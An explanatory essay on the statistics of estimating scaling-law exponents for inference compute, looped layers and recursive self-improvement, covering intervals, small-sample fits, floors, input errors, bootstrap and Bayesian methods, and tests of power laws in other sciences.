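# How reliably scaling exponents for inference compute and recursion can be estimated

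## Power laws, exponents and the two meanings of recursion

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI system's performance to the amount of a resource that went into it: training data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or compute (the amount of arithmetic the computers do). AI companies fit these formulas to small experiments before they pay for large ones. Forecasters use them to estimate what systems will do with a hundred or ten thousand times today's compute, and how fast progress will be once AI systems do much of the research.

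Most scaling laws are power laws. A power law has the form y = a·x^b, where x is the input, y is the output, a is a constant and b is the exponent. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^b, whatever the starting value of x. The table shows this for exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, with a equal to 1. For contrast, the last column increases by one unit each time x is multiplied by ten.

| Input x | x^0.3 | x^0.4 | 1 + log₁₀ x |
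|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 39.8 | 5 |

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log y = log a + b·log x. A power law is therefore a straight line on a log-log plot, where equal distances along either axis represent equal multiplications, and the slope of the line is the exponent b. Each tenfold increase in the input is called a decade, so the table spans four decades.

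Economists call this slope an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. At an exponent of 0.3, one percent more input gives about 0.3 percent more output. Any smooth curve has an elasticity at each point, but it is constant only for a power law. Anyone who extrapolates with a single exponent therefore assumes that the elasticity will not change.

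Uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a trend is extrapolated. Suppose a laboratory has measured a trend up to today's compute and cannot tell whether the exponent is 0.3 or 0.4. At ten times today's compute, the two forecasts differ by about a quarter, which ordinary noise could hide. At 10,000 times today's compute, an exponent of 0.3 gives a 16-fold gain and 0.4 gives a 40-fold gain.

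Small exponents are a bigger problem when working backwards from a target to the compute it requires. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses the example of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which a language model's loss (its error at predicting the next piece of text) is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.05. Halving the loss then takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. It would take about 100,000 times the compute if the exponent were 0.06, and more than 30 million times if it were 0.04.

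Many scaling laws also include a floor, a level of error that remains however much of the input one adds. Only the error above the floor then follows a power law, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a mistake about the floor distorts the exponent. The distortion can be large. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, which has a floor, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute, an exponent of roughly 0.15. The 0.05 and the 0.15 come from different experiments, but the loss is also measured from a different zero point in each, which alone would change the exponent.

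### What the vertical axis measures

Charts of inference compute often show a different kind of straight line, because only the compute axis is logarithmic. The line then represents a log-linear trend: each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, as in the last column of the table. OpenAI used such a chart when it introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, plotting accuracy on a mathematics contest against compute. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a roughly log-linear trend in cybersecurity tests, where each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

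A log-linear trend has no single power-law exponent. If a system gains ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 30% multiplies its score by 1.5, a local exponent of 0.18, while going from 60% to 70% multiplies it by 1.17, a local exponent of 0.07. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) notes that results from repeated attempts typically look straight between about 20% and 80% but form an S-curve over a wider range.

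Whether a process follows a power law, and with what exponent, can depend on how its results are measured, as an exact example shows. Suppose a system makes n independent attempts at a task, and the best of them competes against one further attempt by the same system. All n + 1 attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the n attempts win with probability n/(n + 1), which is 91% for ten attempts, 99% for a hundred and 99.9% for a thousand. This win rate flattens out and follows no power law. The odds of winning are n to 1, a power law with exponent 1, and the rate of losing is 1/(n + 1), which for large n is a power law with exponent −1. Elo, the rating scale from chess, is a logarithm of the odds, so it rises linearly with log n and does not follow a power law either. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove that the gain is exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold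 increase in n, whatever the task, provided the scores vary continuously.

The same thing happens with benchmarks, though they are messier. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models on many compute budgets and found that raw accuracy did not follow a simple power law. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the curve bent upward at low compute and downward at high compute. The negative logarithm of accuracy did follow a power law, which predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. *Universal scaling law* (2026) also covers HellaSwag, but fits its power law to the log-odds of accuracy, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones after an allowance for guessing. Both fits may be good, but their exponents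 are not comparable because they describe different quantities.

The right measure depends on what the user wants from the system. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two programmers. One checks an AI's code at regular intervals and cares about accuracy within each interval, which cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to leave the AI alone for as long as possible. If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy per step by less than one percentage point, but it increases the longest task with an even chance of success from about 69 steps to about 693. This is a simple model of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Forecasters will therefore see the same progress as a power law if they measure time horizons and as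 a plateau if they measure accuracy.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation that a model uses to answer a question after it has been trained. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The two basic ways to use more of it are parallel and serial scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many independent attempts, and a procedure such as a majority vote or an automatic checker picks among them. In serial scaling, the model works longer on one attempt, by extending its chain of reasoning or repeatedly revising its work. Many systems combine the two.

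Studies of parallel scaling often report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This measure is generous because, as Zhao points out, a correct answer helps only if someone can recognise it among the attempts. Zhao also notes that extra attempts add little if they all make the same mistake.

Serial scaling has its own complication, because an agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) decides how to use its budget. Liu and colleagues ran four coding agents on fourteen open-ended problems with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in budget, faster than independent attempts would have. In the pooled results, all four had dropped below that rate by the largest budgets. Extrapolating from those agents' early gains would therefore have overestimated their later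 ones.

The slope also depends on the test and its rules. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger compute budgets than usual. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, kept rising well beyond the typical published budget, while scores on some other benchmarks rose much less. Parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works inside a persistent computer environment. Feedback on whether an answer was correct mattered a lot on some benchmarks and less on others. Zhao concludes that a single exponent for inference compute is less stable than a family of exponents, one for each combination of task, checker and method of using the compute. That seems right, and it means that an inference exponent is defined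 only when all three are specified.

### Repeated layers and recursive improvement

Recursion has two largely unrelated meanings in this field. One is computation repeated inside a model. An ordinary language model passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A looped model runs some of those layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. The recurrence exponent φ is defined so that running a block of layers r times makes its parameters count as r^φ times as many. A repeat helps as much as a new set of layers if φ = 1, and not at all if φ = 0. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) estimates φ at 0.46, so running the shared layers four times makes their parameters count as about 1.9 times as many.

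The other meaning is AI that helps to build better AI, usually called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues complain that definitions of the term are inconsistent, with some covering almost any technology that contributes to its own improvement and others requiring full automation of the research. Ord (2026) uses it broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for everything from cases where humans still do nearly all the work to cases where AI does all of it. The exponent for recursive self-improvement is the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

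This second kind of exponent has a threshold at 1. A common model, which Ord examines, makes the rate of improvement proportional to the current level of capability raised to some power. If the power is 0.9, each doubling of capability takes about 7% longer than the one before, so after ten doublings the next takes twice as long as the first. If it is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time, and capability becomes infinite after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling. Ord treats this result as a sign that the model must break down somewhere before that point. Even so, a difference of 0.2 in the power determines whether doublings slow down or keep getting faster. This power is not the same number as the returns to research, but when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, both cross 1 at the same point.

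Ord also shows that whether progress becomes infinite in finite time depends partly on the assumption of a power law. If the rate of improvement grows as capability times the logarithm of capability, progress is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. Estimating an exponent cannot determine which formula applies.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Every exponent above is an estimate and should be reported with a range. Schwethelm and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53 for φ. If many teams repeated the study and each calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true exponent.

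A prediction interval is a range for a new measurement, such as the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. It is wider than the confidence interval for the trend at the same point, because it includes the scatter of individual results around the trend as well as the uncertainty in the trend itself. Forecasters mostly need prediction intervals, but publications mostly give confidence intervals, if they give any.

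Even a narrow confidence interval for an exponent gives less precise predictions further beyond the tested range. At four passes, the interval for φ means that the shared layers count between 1.8 and 2.1 times. At 64 passes, eight times as many as the team tested, they would count between 5.5 and 9.1 times, assuming that the formula still holds and the new models resemble the old ones. When Schwethelm and colleagues changed the training method, φ fell to 0.38, and when they changed the architecture, it rose to 0.65. Both values lie outside the interval, which accounts for noise within one recipe but not for the choice of recipe.

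A wide interval matters more for returns to research, because a range from 0.8 to 1.3 would allow either a slowdown or an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge "vast uncertainty in both the data and model" behind their calibration. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence. The question is whether anyone knows these exponents well enough to support the forecasts based on them.

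## What a fit to a few points can and cannot show

The usual way to estimate an exponent is least squares, which finds the straight line on a log-log plot with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. It gives a slope for any two or more points, even if they are poor evidence of the true slope. If the true relation is a straight line with random noise around it, standard formulas give the likely size of the error. Those formulas can be badly wrong if the relation is curved, and a handful of points is often too few to show the curve.

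### The standard error of a slope

The standard error of a slope is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth across many repetitions of the same experiment. UNC's *Inference in Simple Linear Regression* gives the formula:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

For a power law, xᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of the i-th input and x̄ is the average of those logarithms. The numerator, s, is the residual scatter, roughly the typical vertical gap between a point and the line. The denominator measures how widely the inputs are spread. Halving the scatter halves the standard error, and so does spreading the same number of points over twice as many decades.

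A 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors on either side of the slope, where t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. With hundreds of points, t is about 1.96. It is larger with few points because the analyst has to estimate the scatter from those same points, which may lie close to a line by chance. Purdue's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* gives a multiplier of 4.30 for four points and 12.7 for three. Four points drawn from a noisy straight line will show less than a quarter of the true scatter about 6% of the time, so a close fit to four points is weak evidence that the noise is small.

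Suppose a team measures a system at inputs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the scatter is 0.1 in log₁₀, so a typical point is off by a factor of about 1.26. The logarithms of the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their squared deviations from the average of 1.5 add up to 5. The standard error of the exponent is therefore 0.1/√5, or 0.045, and multiplying by 4.30 gives an interval of ±0.19. For an estimate of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.69. If the four points span only one decade, the interval grows to ±0.58, which includes zero for the same estimate. The table gives the intervals for other numbers of evenly spaced points with the same scatter.

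| Points | t multiplier | 95% interval, three decades | 95% interval, one decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | ±0.60 | ±1.80 |
| 4 | 4.30 | ±0.19 | ±0.58 |
| 6 | 2.78 | ±0.11 | ±0.33 |
| 10 | 2.31 | ±0.08 | ±0.23 |

Ten points over one decade give a wider interval than four points over three decades. But extending the range takes far more compute than adding points inside it, because each extra decade needs a run ten times as large as the largest so far. If the team knows from many repeated runs that the scatter is 0.1, it can use a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 4.30, which shrinks the interval for four points over three decades from ±0.19 to ±0.09.

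Some published exponents rest on samples of this size. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, a fit to 15 points gave an exponent of 0.88 with a standard error of 0.06. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a fit to six points covering distances from 1 to 32 gave 0.94, with a standard error of 0.13 from the formula. Multiplying that error by 2.78, the multiplier for six points, gives a 95% interval of about ±0.36.

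### Extrapolating the line

Forecasters need the height of the line at some input beyond the data, and the error there comes from two sources. The whole line may be too high or too low, and it may also be tilted. Penn State's online statistics course combines the two in one formula for the uncertainty of the fitted mean at an input x*:

± t · s · √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The second term under the root represents the tilt, and it grows as x* moves away from the centre of the data. The course's example relates skin cancer deaths to latitude in 49 American states. At 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude, the 95% interval for the mean spans 11 deaths per 10 million people. At 28 degrees it spans about 30.

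In the example with four points over three decades, the centre of the data is at 1.5 on the logarithmic axis, and a forecast two decades beyond the last point is at 5, a distance of 3.5. The square root is then 1.64, and multiplying it by 0.1 and by 4.30 gives ±0.71 in log₁₀. This is a factor of about five each way, so the top of the band is about 26 times the bottom. With three points over the same three decades, the factor would be about 170 each way, and with ten it would be 1.9. A prediction interval for a single new measurement adds 1 under the root, which raises the factor for four points from about five to nearly seven. The increase is small because, this far from the data, most of the uncertainty comes from the slope rather than the noise in the new measurement.

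According to Penn State, the formula is valid only for inputs within the range of the data, and only where the relation is linear. A scaling forecast goes beyond that range by design. The factor of five is therefore the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the straight line continued for another two orders of magnitude. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) similarly says that the widening band it draws around a set of synthetic training runs holds only if both the floor and the power law are right.

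### Curves that look straight

Fitting the wrong formula can give a badly wrong exponent even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a system's error is exactly 0.1 + x^−0.5, so the error never falls below a floor of 0.1 and the true exponent (ignoring its sign) is 0.5. At inputs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the errors are 1.1, 0.416, 0.2 and 0.132. An analyst who ignores the floor and fits a straight line on log-log axes gets an exponent of 0.31, yet R-squared, the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, is 0.97.

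The usual 95% interval for this fit, 0.14 to 0.47, excludes the true value. The measurements contain no noise, so the standard error formula is counting the curve's bend as random scatter. Subtracting a floor before fitting helps only if the floor is accurate, as the table shows.

| Floor subtracted | Fitted exponent | R-squared | Forecast error at x = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.970 | 0.028 |
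| 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.996 | 0.087 |
| 0.10 (true) | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.103 |
| 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.986 | 0.121 |

All four rows have an R-squared high enough to reassure most readers, although their exponents differ by a factor of two. The straight line's exponent is too small, which suggests slow progress, but its forecast of 0.028 is far too optimistic because it is below the floor. The line averages over a curve whose local exponent falls from 0.45 at the first point to 0.12 at the last, and it extends that average into a region where almost no improvement remains.

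Real training data show the same bias. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily make the estimated exponent less than half its proper value. Estimating the floor from the data avoids the bias but adds a third parameter to the slope and intercept. Four points then leave only one spare point to measure the noise, and the multiplier rises back to about 12.7.

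R-squared is a poor guide to whether data follow a power law because it mostly measures how large the trend is compared with the scatter. With an exponent of 0.5 and scatter of 0.1, four points spread over a 1,000-fold range typically have an R-squared of about 0.98, while four points spread over a tenfold range have one of about 0.88, even though the same law holds in both cases. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), which deals with the related problem of fitting probability distributions, warns that a power law can account for most of the variance in data that do not follow one. A high R-squared is therefore not evidence of a power law.

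*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that if the true quantity is a sum of several power laws with positive weights, a single power law fitted to it will under-predict every value beyond the data. A floor counts as a power law with exponent zero, which is why the straight line above forecast too little error. The theorem also applies to growing quantities. If the true quantity is x^0.3 + 0.1·x^0.8, the same four inputs give an exponent of 0.49 with an R-squared of 0.99. At an input of 100,000, the line predicts 276, but the true value is 1,032. A small component with a high exponent can be almost undetectable in the data and still dominate at larger inputs. The paper adds that components that saturate can cause over-prediction.

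Fitting all the components at once is seldom feasible. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) examines a seven-parameter formula with three power laws and a floor. It finds that the fit is severely ill-conditioned over a narrow range of model sizes, so tiny changes in the data can cause large changes in the fitted parameters. It proposes either widening the range or using a simpler formula with one effective exponent, which describes the measured region but may differ from the final slope.

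Even a formula of the right shape can fit the data well without determining the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an algorithm that searches the whole range of allowed parameters, discarding regions that cannot contain a good fit. On a synthetic data set, it certified two curves as within 1% of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the tested range, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ordinary software would have returned one or the other depending on where it started its search. On four published sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed 14- to 146-fold. Part of this spread comes from a poor search, because the standard procedure missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. Neither result is a confidence interval, since a 1% tolerance corresponds to no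 particular probability, but they show that choosing the best-fitting curve can be arbitrary.

Adding runs does not fully make up for a narrow range of model sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared several independent estimates of a scaling law, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data, and such laws had extrapolated accurately over one order of magnitude. Further out, the curves diverged because each had a different estimate of the floor, the loss at which the curve levels off, which eventually determines the forecast. The model sizes span slightly less than a factor of ten, too narrow a range to show where the floor is.

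### Errors in the input

Least squares assumes that the analyst knows each input exactly. That is nearly true for a laboratory that counts its own compute, but outsiders often have to guess how much compute or research effort went into a system. Random errors in the input make the fitted slope too shallow. The slope equals the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, and errors unrelated to anything else increase the variance but leave the covariance unchanged on average.

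The fitted slope is therefore the true slope multiplied by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true inputs and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose that, in log₁₀ units, the true inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, which means a typical error is a factor of two. The multiplier is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.735, so a true exponent of 0.4 would appear as 0.29. More data of the same quality would narrow the interval around 0.29 without correcting the bias.

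Dividing the estimate by 0.74 would undo the bias, but only if you know the size of the errors. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 would shrink the slope by 14%, and errors of 0.4 would shrink it by 39%. A wide range of inputs is again the best protection. For inputs spread evenly over three decades, like the four points above, errors of 0.3 would shrink the slope by only about 7%.

The formula fails in several common situations:

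- A mistake that multiplies every input by the same factor moves the line sideways and leaves the slope alone.
- If a researcher sets a target budget and the actual compute strays randomly around it, the errors are independent of the recorded inputs instead of the true ones, and a straight-line fit has no such bias.
- Errors that grow or shrink systematically with the input can tilt the line either way. So can a mistaken estimate that enters both the input and the output, as may happen when an analyst calculates both from the same guess about compute.
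- In a regression with several inputs, such as researchers and computers, errors in one input can also distort the exponent of the other.

The formula also describes the average result in large samples. With four points, chance can easily outweigh the shrinkage.

### What the intervals capture

For formulas more complicated than a straight line, researchers often use a bootstrap, which estimates the interval by simulation instead of algebra. They draw at random from the original data to create a new data set, refit the formula, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Some draw whole data points with replacement, so a point may appear more than once or not at all. Others keep the inputs fixed and shuffle the residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the fitted curve.

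*M3* (2026), a paper on a model of trading in financial markets, fits a formula to 20 losses, one for each combination of five model sizes and four amounts of data, and redraws the residuals 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. One exponent is 0.379, with a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.510. The paper notes that this interval assumes the chosen formula is correct and leaves out the variation between repeated training runs, because each combination has only one run.

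A bootstrap interval can also be too narrow because the resamples overlap heavily. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies repeated layers in models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The team refitted its law 100 times, each time on 90% of the observations drawn without replacement, and took the narrow range of results as a sign that the estimates were stable. But because any two of those subsets share most of their data, refits of a well-behaved estimate vary only about a third as much as the estimate would across fresh experiments. A proper interval would be roughly three times as wide. The same design also came out best in all 100 refits, but the overlap makes that agreement weaker evidence of stability too.

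With very few points the bootstrap stops working. If an analyst redraws three points with replacement, two-thirds of the new sets contain only two different points, and one in nine contains a single point and has no slope at all. When only three of their WikiText measurements of another exponent had clearly settled, Cagnetta and colleagues called the three-point bootstrap "essentially degenerate" and used four points for the error estimate. Shuffling the residuals of a four-point fit typically gives an interval about a third of its proper width unless the analyst corrects it. The fitted line lies closer to the points than the true line does, so the residuals are too small, and the bootstrap has no t multiplier to compensate.

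The interval also doesn't account for the choice of which points to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how fast loss falls with more training data on TinyStories. The first five points gave a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.177 to 0.195 for the exponent, and the first twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175. The intervals do not overlap, even though the twelve points include the first five. The researchers had expected the power law to fail for large data sets because their models could read only a limited stretch of text at once, so the difference is not a mistake. But a reader who saw only one interval would trust it far too much.

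Some published intervals describe a quantity other than the exponent. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 95% intervals from 10,000 resamples for the prediction error of its laws. The resampling changes only which test configurations count towards the average, while the fitted laws stay fixed. The paper states that the intervals leave out the uncertainty of the fit and the variation between training runs.

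Jacobian-based intervals are faster to compute. The Jacobian lists how much the forecast changes when each fitted parameter changes slightly. The analyst combines it with the estimated errors of the parameters, including how those errors vary together, to get the forecast's standard error, then multiplies by a critical value from the t-distribution to get the interval's half-width. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. From models trained on up to 3 billion image-caption pairs, they predicted that one trained on 12.8 billion would classify 79.6% of a standard set of images correctly, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier team had measured 79.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier model saw the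 same data about nine times, while the forecast assumed little repetition. Still, it shows that a dense set of measurements can support a precise forecast a short way beyond the data.

The Jacobian describes only small changes around one best fit. A law with a floor often has a curved valley of nearly equal fits, in which a higher floor goes with a higher exponent. The Jacobian gives the valley's direction at the best fit but can miss how it curves farther away. It would also miss a second valley of the kind Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for.

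A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different exponents are before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. It handles curved valleys well and can include uncertainty about the floor or errors in the inputs. With few points, though, much of the answer comes from the prior. Suppose four points over one decade give an exponent of 0.5, with a known scatter of 0.1, and the prior is centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior is then centred on 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.53. That looks much better than ±0.58, but the prior supplied 64% of the weight. This is fine if the prior rests on good evidence from similar systems, but misleading if readers think the estimate came mainly from the data.

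None of these methods accounts for the error from choosing the wrong formula. If the true curve has a floor and the analyst fits a straight line, every bootstrap fit will also be a straight line, and a Bayesian posterior will concentrate around the best straight line. An analyst can average over several formulas, but only those that someone thought to include. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) discusses this problem for the exponents that relate a city's size to its other properties. It states that when the data do not fit the model, an interval that excludes an exponent of 1 does not prove that the true relation is nonlinear.

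### Comparing formulas with four to ten points

The intervals depend on the formula, so it would help to use the data to choose it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores each formula by how badly it fits, plus a penalty of 2 for every parameter, and the lowest score is best. In small samples the penalty is too weak. If four points come from a noisy straight line, plain AIC selects a curve with one extra parameter 57% of the time. With ten points it still does so about a quarter of the time.

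A corrected version, AICc, penalizes extra parameters more heavily in small samples, which shows how little information a few points carry. For a straight line through four points, AICc is undefined because its formula divides by zero. With six points, a curve with a floor beats the straight line only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by a factor of about 150. With ten points, the required cut is 45%, and mistaken choices of the curve fall to about 5%.

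Ten points are therefore enough for AICc to work, but not always enough to detect a real floor. Suppose ten points spread evenly over three orders of magnitude follow 0.1 + x^−0.5 with scatter of 0.1. AICc would detect the floor only about one time in four. With scatter of 0.03, it would do so almost every time. Precise measurements matter more than a better criterion, so training losses, which researchers can measure closely, are more suitable than historical records.

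It is also easier to rule out a very different curve than a similar one. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, giving both a floor and the same number of parameters. With one exception, the mean squared error of the power law was at least five times smaller than that of the exponential. This is good evidence against an exponential, but it doesn't count against a sum of two power laws, which could match the same points and diverge later.

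A more direct test is to fit the smaller runs and compare the fit's predictions with the held-out larger ones, as Nezhurina and colleagues did by fitting only runs below a chosen compute budget. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends such tests and repeated runs. It also recommends looking for a pattern in the residuals, which can reveal a changing slope. With four points, even a clear pattern is weak evidence that the slope changes. In the floor example, the outer two points lie above the straight line and the inner two below it, but noise alone around a straight line gives that pattern about 20% of the time.

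A held-out test on four points is just as weak. A line through the first three points of the floor example predicts an error of 0.082 at x = 1,000, but the true value is 0.132. With scatter of 0.1, the 95% prediction interval from three points extends a factor of about 200 each way. Even if the analyst knew the scatter in advance, the interval would extend a factor of 2.3 each way and still include the true value, so the wrong formula would pass the test. Eight or ten points allow a serious test, but only over the range held out. If a law correctly predicts the last decade of x, a forecast over four more decades still depends on the formula continuing to hold.

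Researchers can also test a whole forecasting method on many past cases, which catches errors from a wrong formula as well as from other sources. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) did this with two versions of a neural network that predicts how models will score later in training. Their ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile should have contained 80% of the actual scores, but contained 74.6% and 77.6%. The ranges were slightly too narrow, but their error is known, which is rare in this field. This kind of test requires many finished runs that resemble the new one, and forecasters of recursive improvement have only one history to learn from.

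## Tests of claimed power laws in other sciences

Researchers have claimed for decades to find power laws in earthquakes, word counts, cities, animals and the internet. Statisticians re-examined many of these claims with stricter methods and found weak support for a large share of them.

Most of this work concerns power laws that describe how often values of different sizes occur, whereas the ones above relate an input to an output. The probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α, at least among large values (the tail). If α is 2.5, values above 10,000 are about 32 times rarer than values above 1,000, and values above 100,000 are about 32 times rarer again.

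### A procedure for testing distributions

Researchers used to sort their values into bins, plot the count in each bin on log-log axes and fit a least-squares line. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tried this on 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 2.5. With bins of equal width, the line gave an exponent of 1.39. With bins that widened in proportion to x, it gave 1.19 with a standard error of only 0.02, so a researcher could not have detected the mistake from the output.

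Their replacement begins with maximum likelihood, which selects the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For continuous data the estimate is

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Here x_min is the lower cutoff, where the power law begins, and n is the number of values at or above it. The standard error of α̂ is roughly (α̂ − 1)/√n. On the artificial data, this method gave α̂ = 2.50 with a standard error of 0.02. With only 100 values, the standard error would be about 0.15.

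The analyst also has to find the cutoff above which the power law holds, because few real quantities follow one at small values. Setting it too low biases the exponent, while a cutoff that is too high discards usable data. The analyst fits an exponent to the values above each of many candidate cutoffs and keeps the cutoff with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. In the paper's tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more values in the tail.

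Even the best-fitting power law may fit badly, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. The test generates thousands of artificial data sets, drawing values above the cutoff from the fitted power law and resampling values below it from the real data. It then estimates a new cutoff and exponent for each set. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data lie from theirs. A p-value of 0.1 or less rejects the power law. Each artificial set needs its own fit because the real data were also compared with a curve fitted to them. Comparing the artificial sets with the original fit would make their distances too large, and the test would reject the power law too rarely.

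Passing the test is weak evidence for a power law when the sample is small. With 100 values from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve), the average p-value was above 0.1, high enough to pass. The last step therefore compares the power law with other distributions by calculating how probable the data are under each. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the other distribution does. A formula estimates how much this logarithm would vary by chance, and the analyst treats the comparison as inconclusive if the logarithm is too close to zero relative to that variation.

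Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test and seven failed, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The sets that passed had a median of 239 values in the tail, compared with 6,794 for the sets that failed, so some of the 17 may have passed only because they had too little data for the test to detect a departure from a power law.

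The power law did less well when compared with rival distributions. The paper calls it truly convincing in only one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, and even there the test could not distinguish it from a lognormal (p = 0.69). The lognormal was ruled out in only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, where the power law had already failed the goodness-of-fit test. Choosing between the two distributions makes little difference within the range of the data, but it can enormously change a forecast of rare events, such as major earthquakes.

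Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter later wrote in *Science* that the overwhelming majority of the power laws examined had failed statistical testing. The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Power Laws* contrasts that claim with the paper they cited for it, by Clauset and his co-authors. The contrast is fair, because only 7 of the paper's 24 claimed power laws failed the goodness-of-fit test. Stumpf and Porter's claim is defensible only if a power law must also fit better than rival distributions and inconclusive comparisons count as failures.

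### Range and mechanism

Critics of power laws usually also want the data to cover a wide range and a mechanism to explain why a power law should arise. A common rule of thumb for the range is a roughly straight line over at least two decades on both axes. A good fit can't identify the mechanism, because many different processes produce the same exponent. For instance, sums of many independent heavy-tailed quantities tend to have a power-law tail whatever the quantities are.

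Many published claims of power laws rest on data that cover too narrow a range of scales. A fractal is a shape that looks similar at different magnifications, so a property such as its measured mass follows a power law in the scale of measurement. For a mathematical fractal, this power law holds over infinitely many decades (factors of 10). In *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals* (1998), Avnir, Biham and colleagues reported the ranges covered by 96 plots in experimental papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1990 and 1996. Most covered between 0.5 and 2 decades, and the distribution was centred on about 1.3 decades, a factor of 20.

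Extending the range can take a very long time. *Scaling Range and Cutoffs in Empirical Fractals* (Malcai, Lidar and colleagues, 1998), which gives the full survey, examines experiments in which a beam deposits atoms on a surface and the atoms gather into branching islands. The islands can grow only until they meet, and the distance between them is proportional to the deposition rate to the power −1/6. At a fixed temperature, making the islands ten times larger would therefore take about a million times as long.

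In *Is Nature Fractal?*, Mandelbrot replied that critics should judge a field by its best work, and that many investigations had begun with data spanning a few orders of magnitude and later covered many. Avnir and colleagues themselves thought short-range power laws were useful because they summarise a complicated shape in one number. That is a fair defence of using these power laws to describe data, but it doesn't support extrapolating from them.

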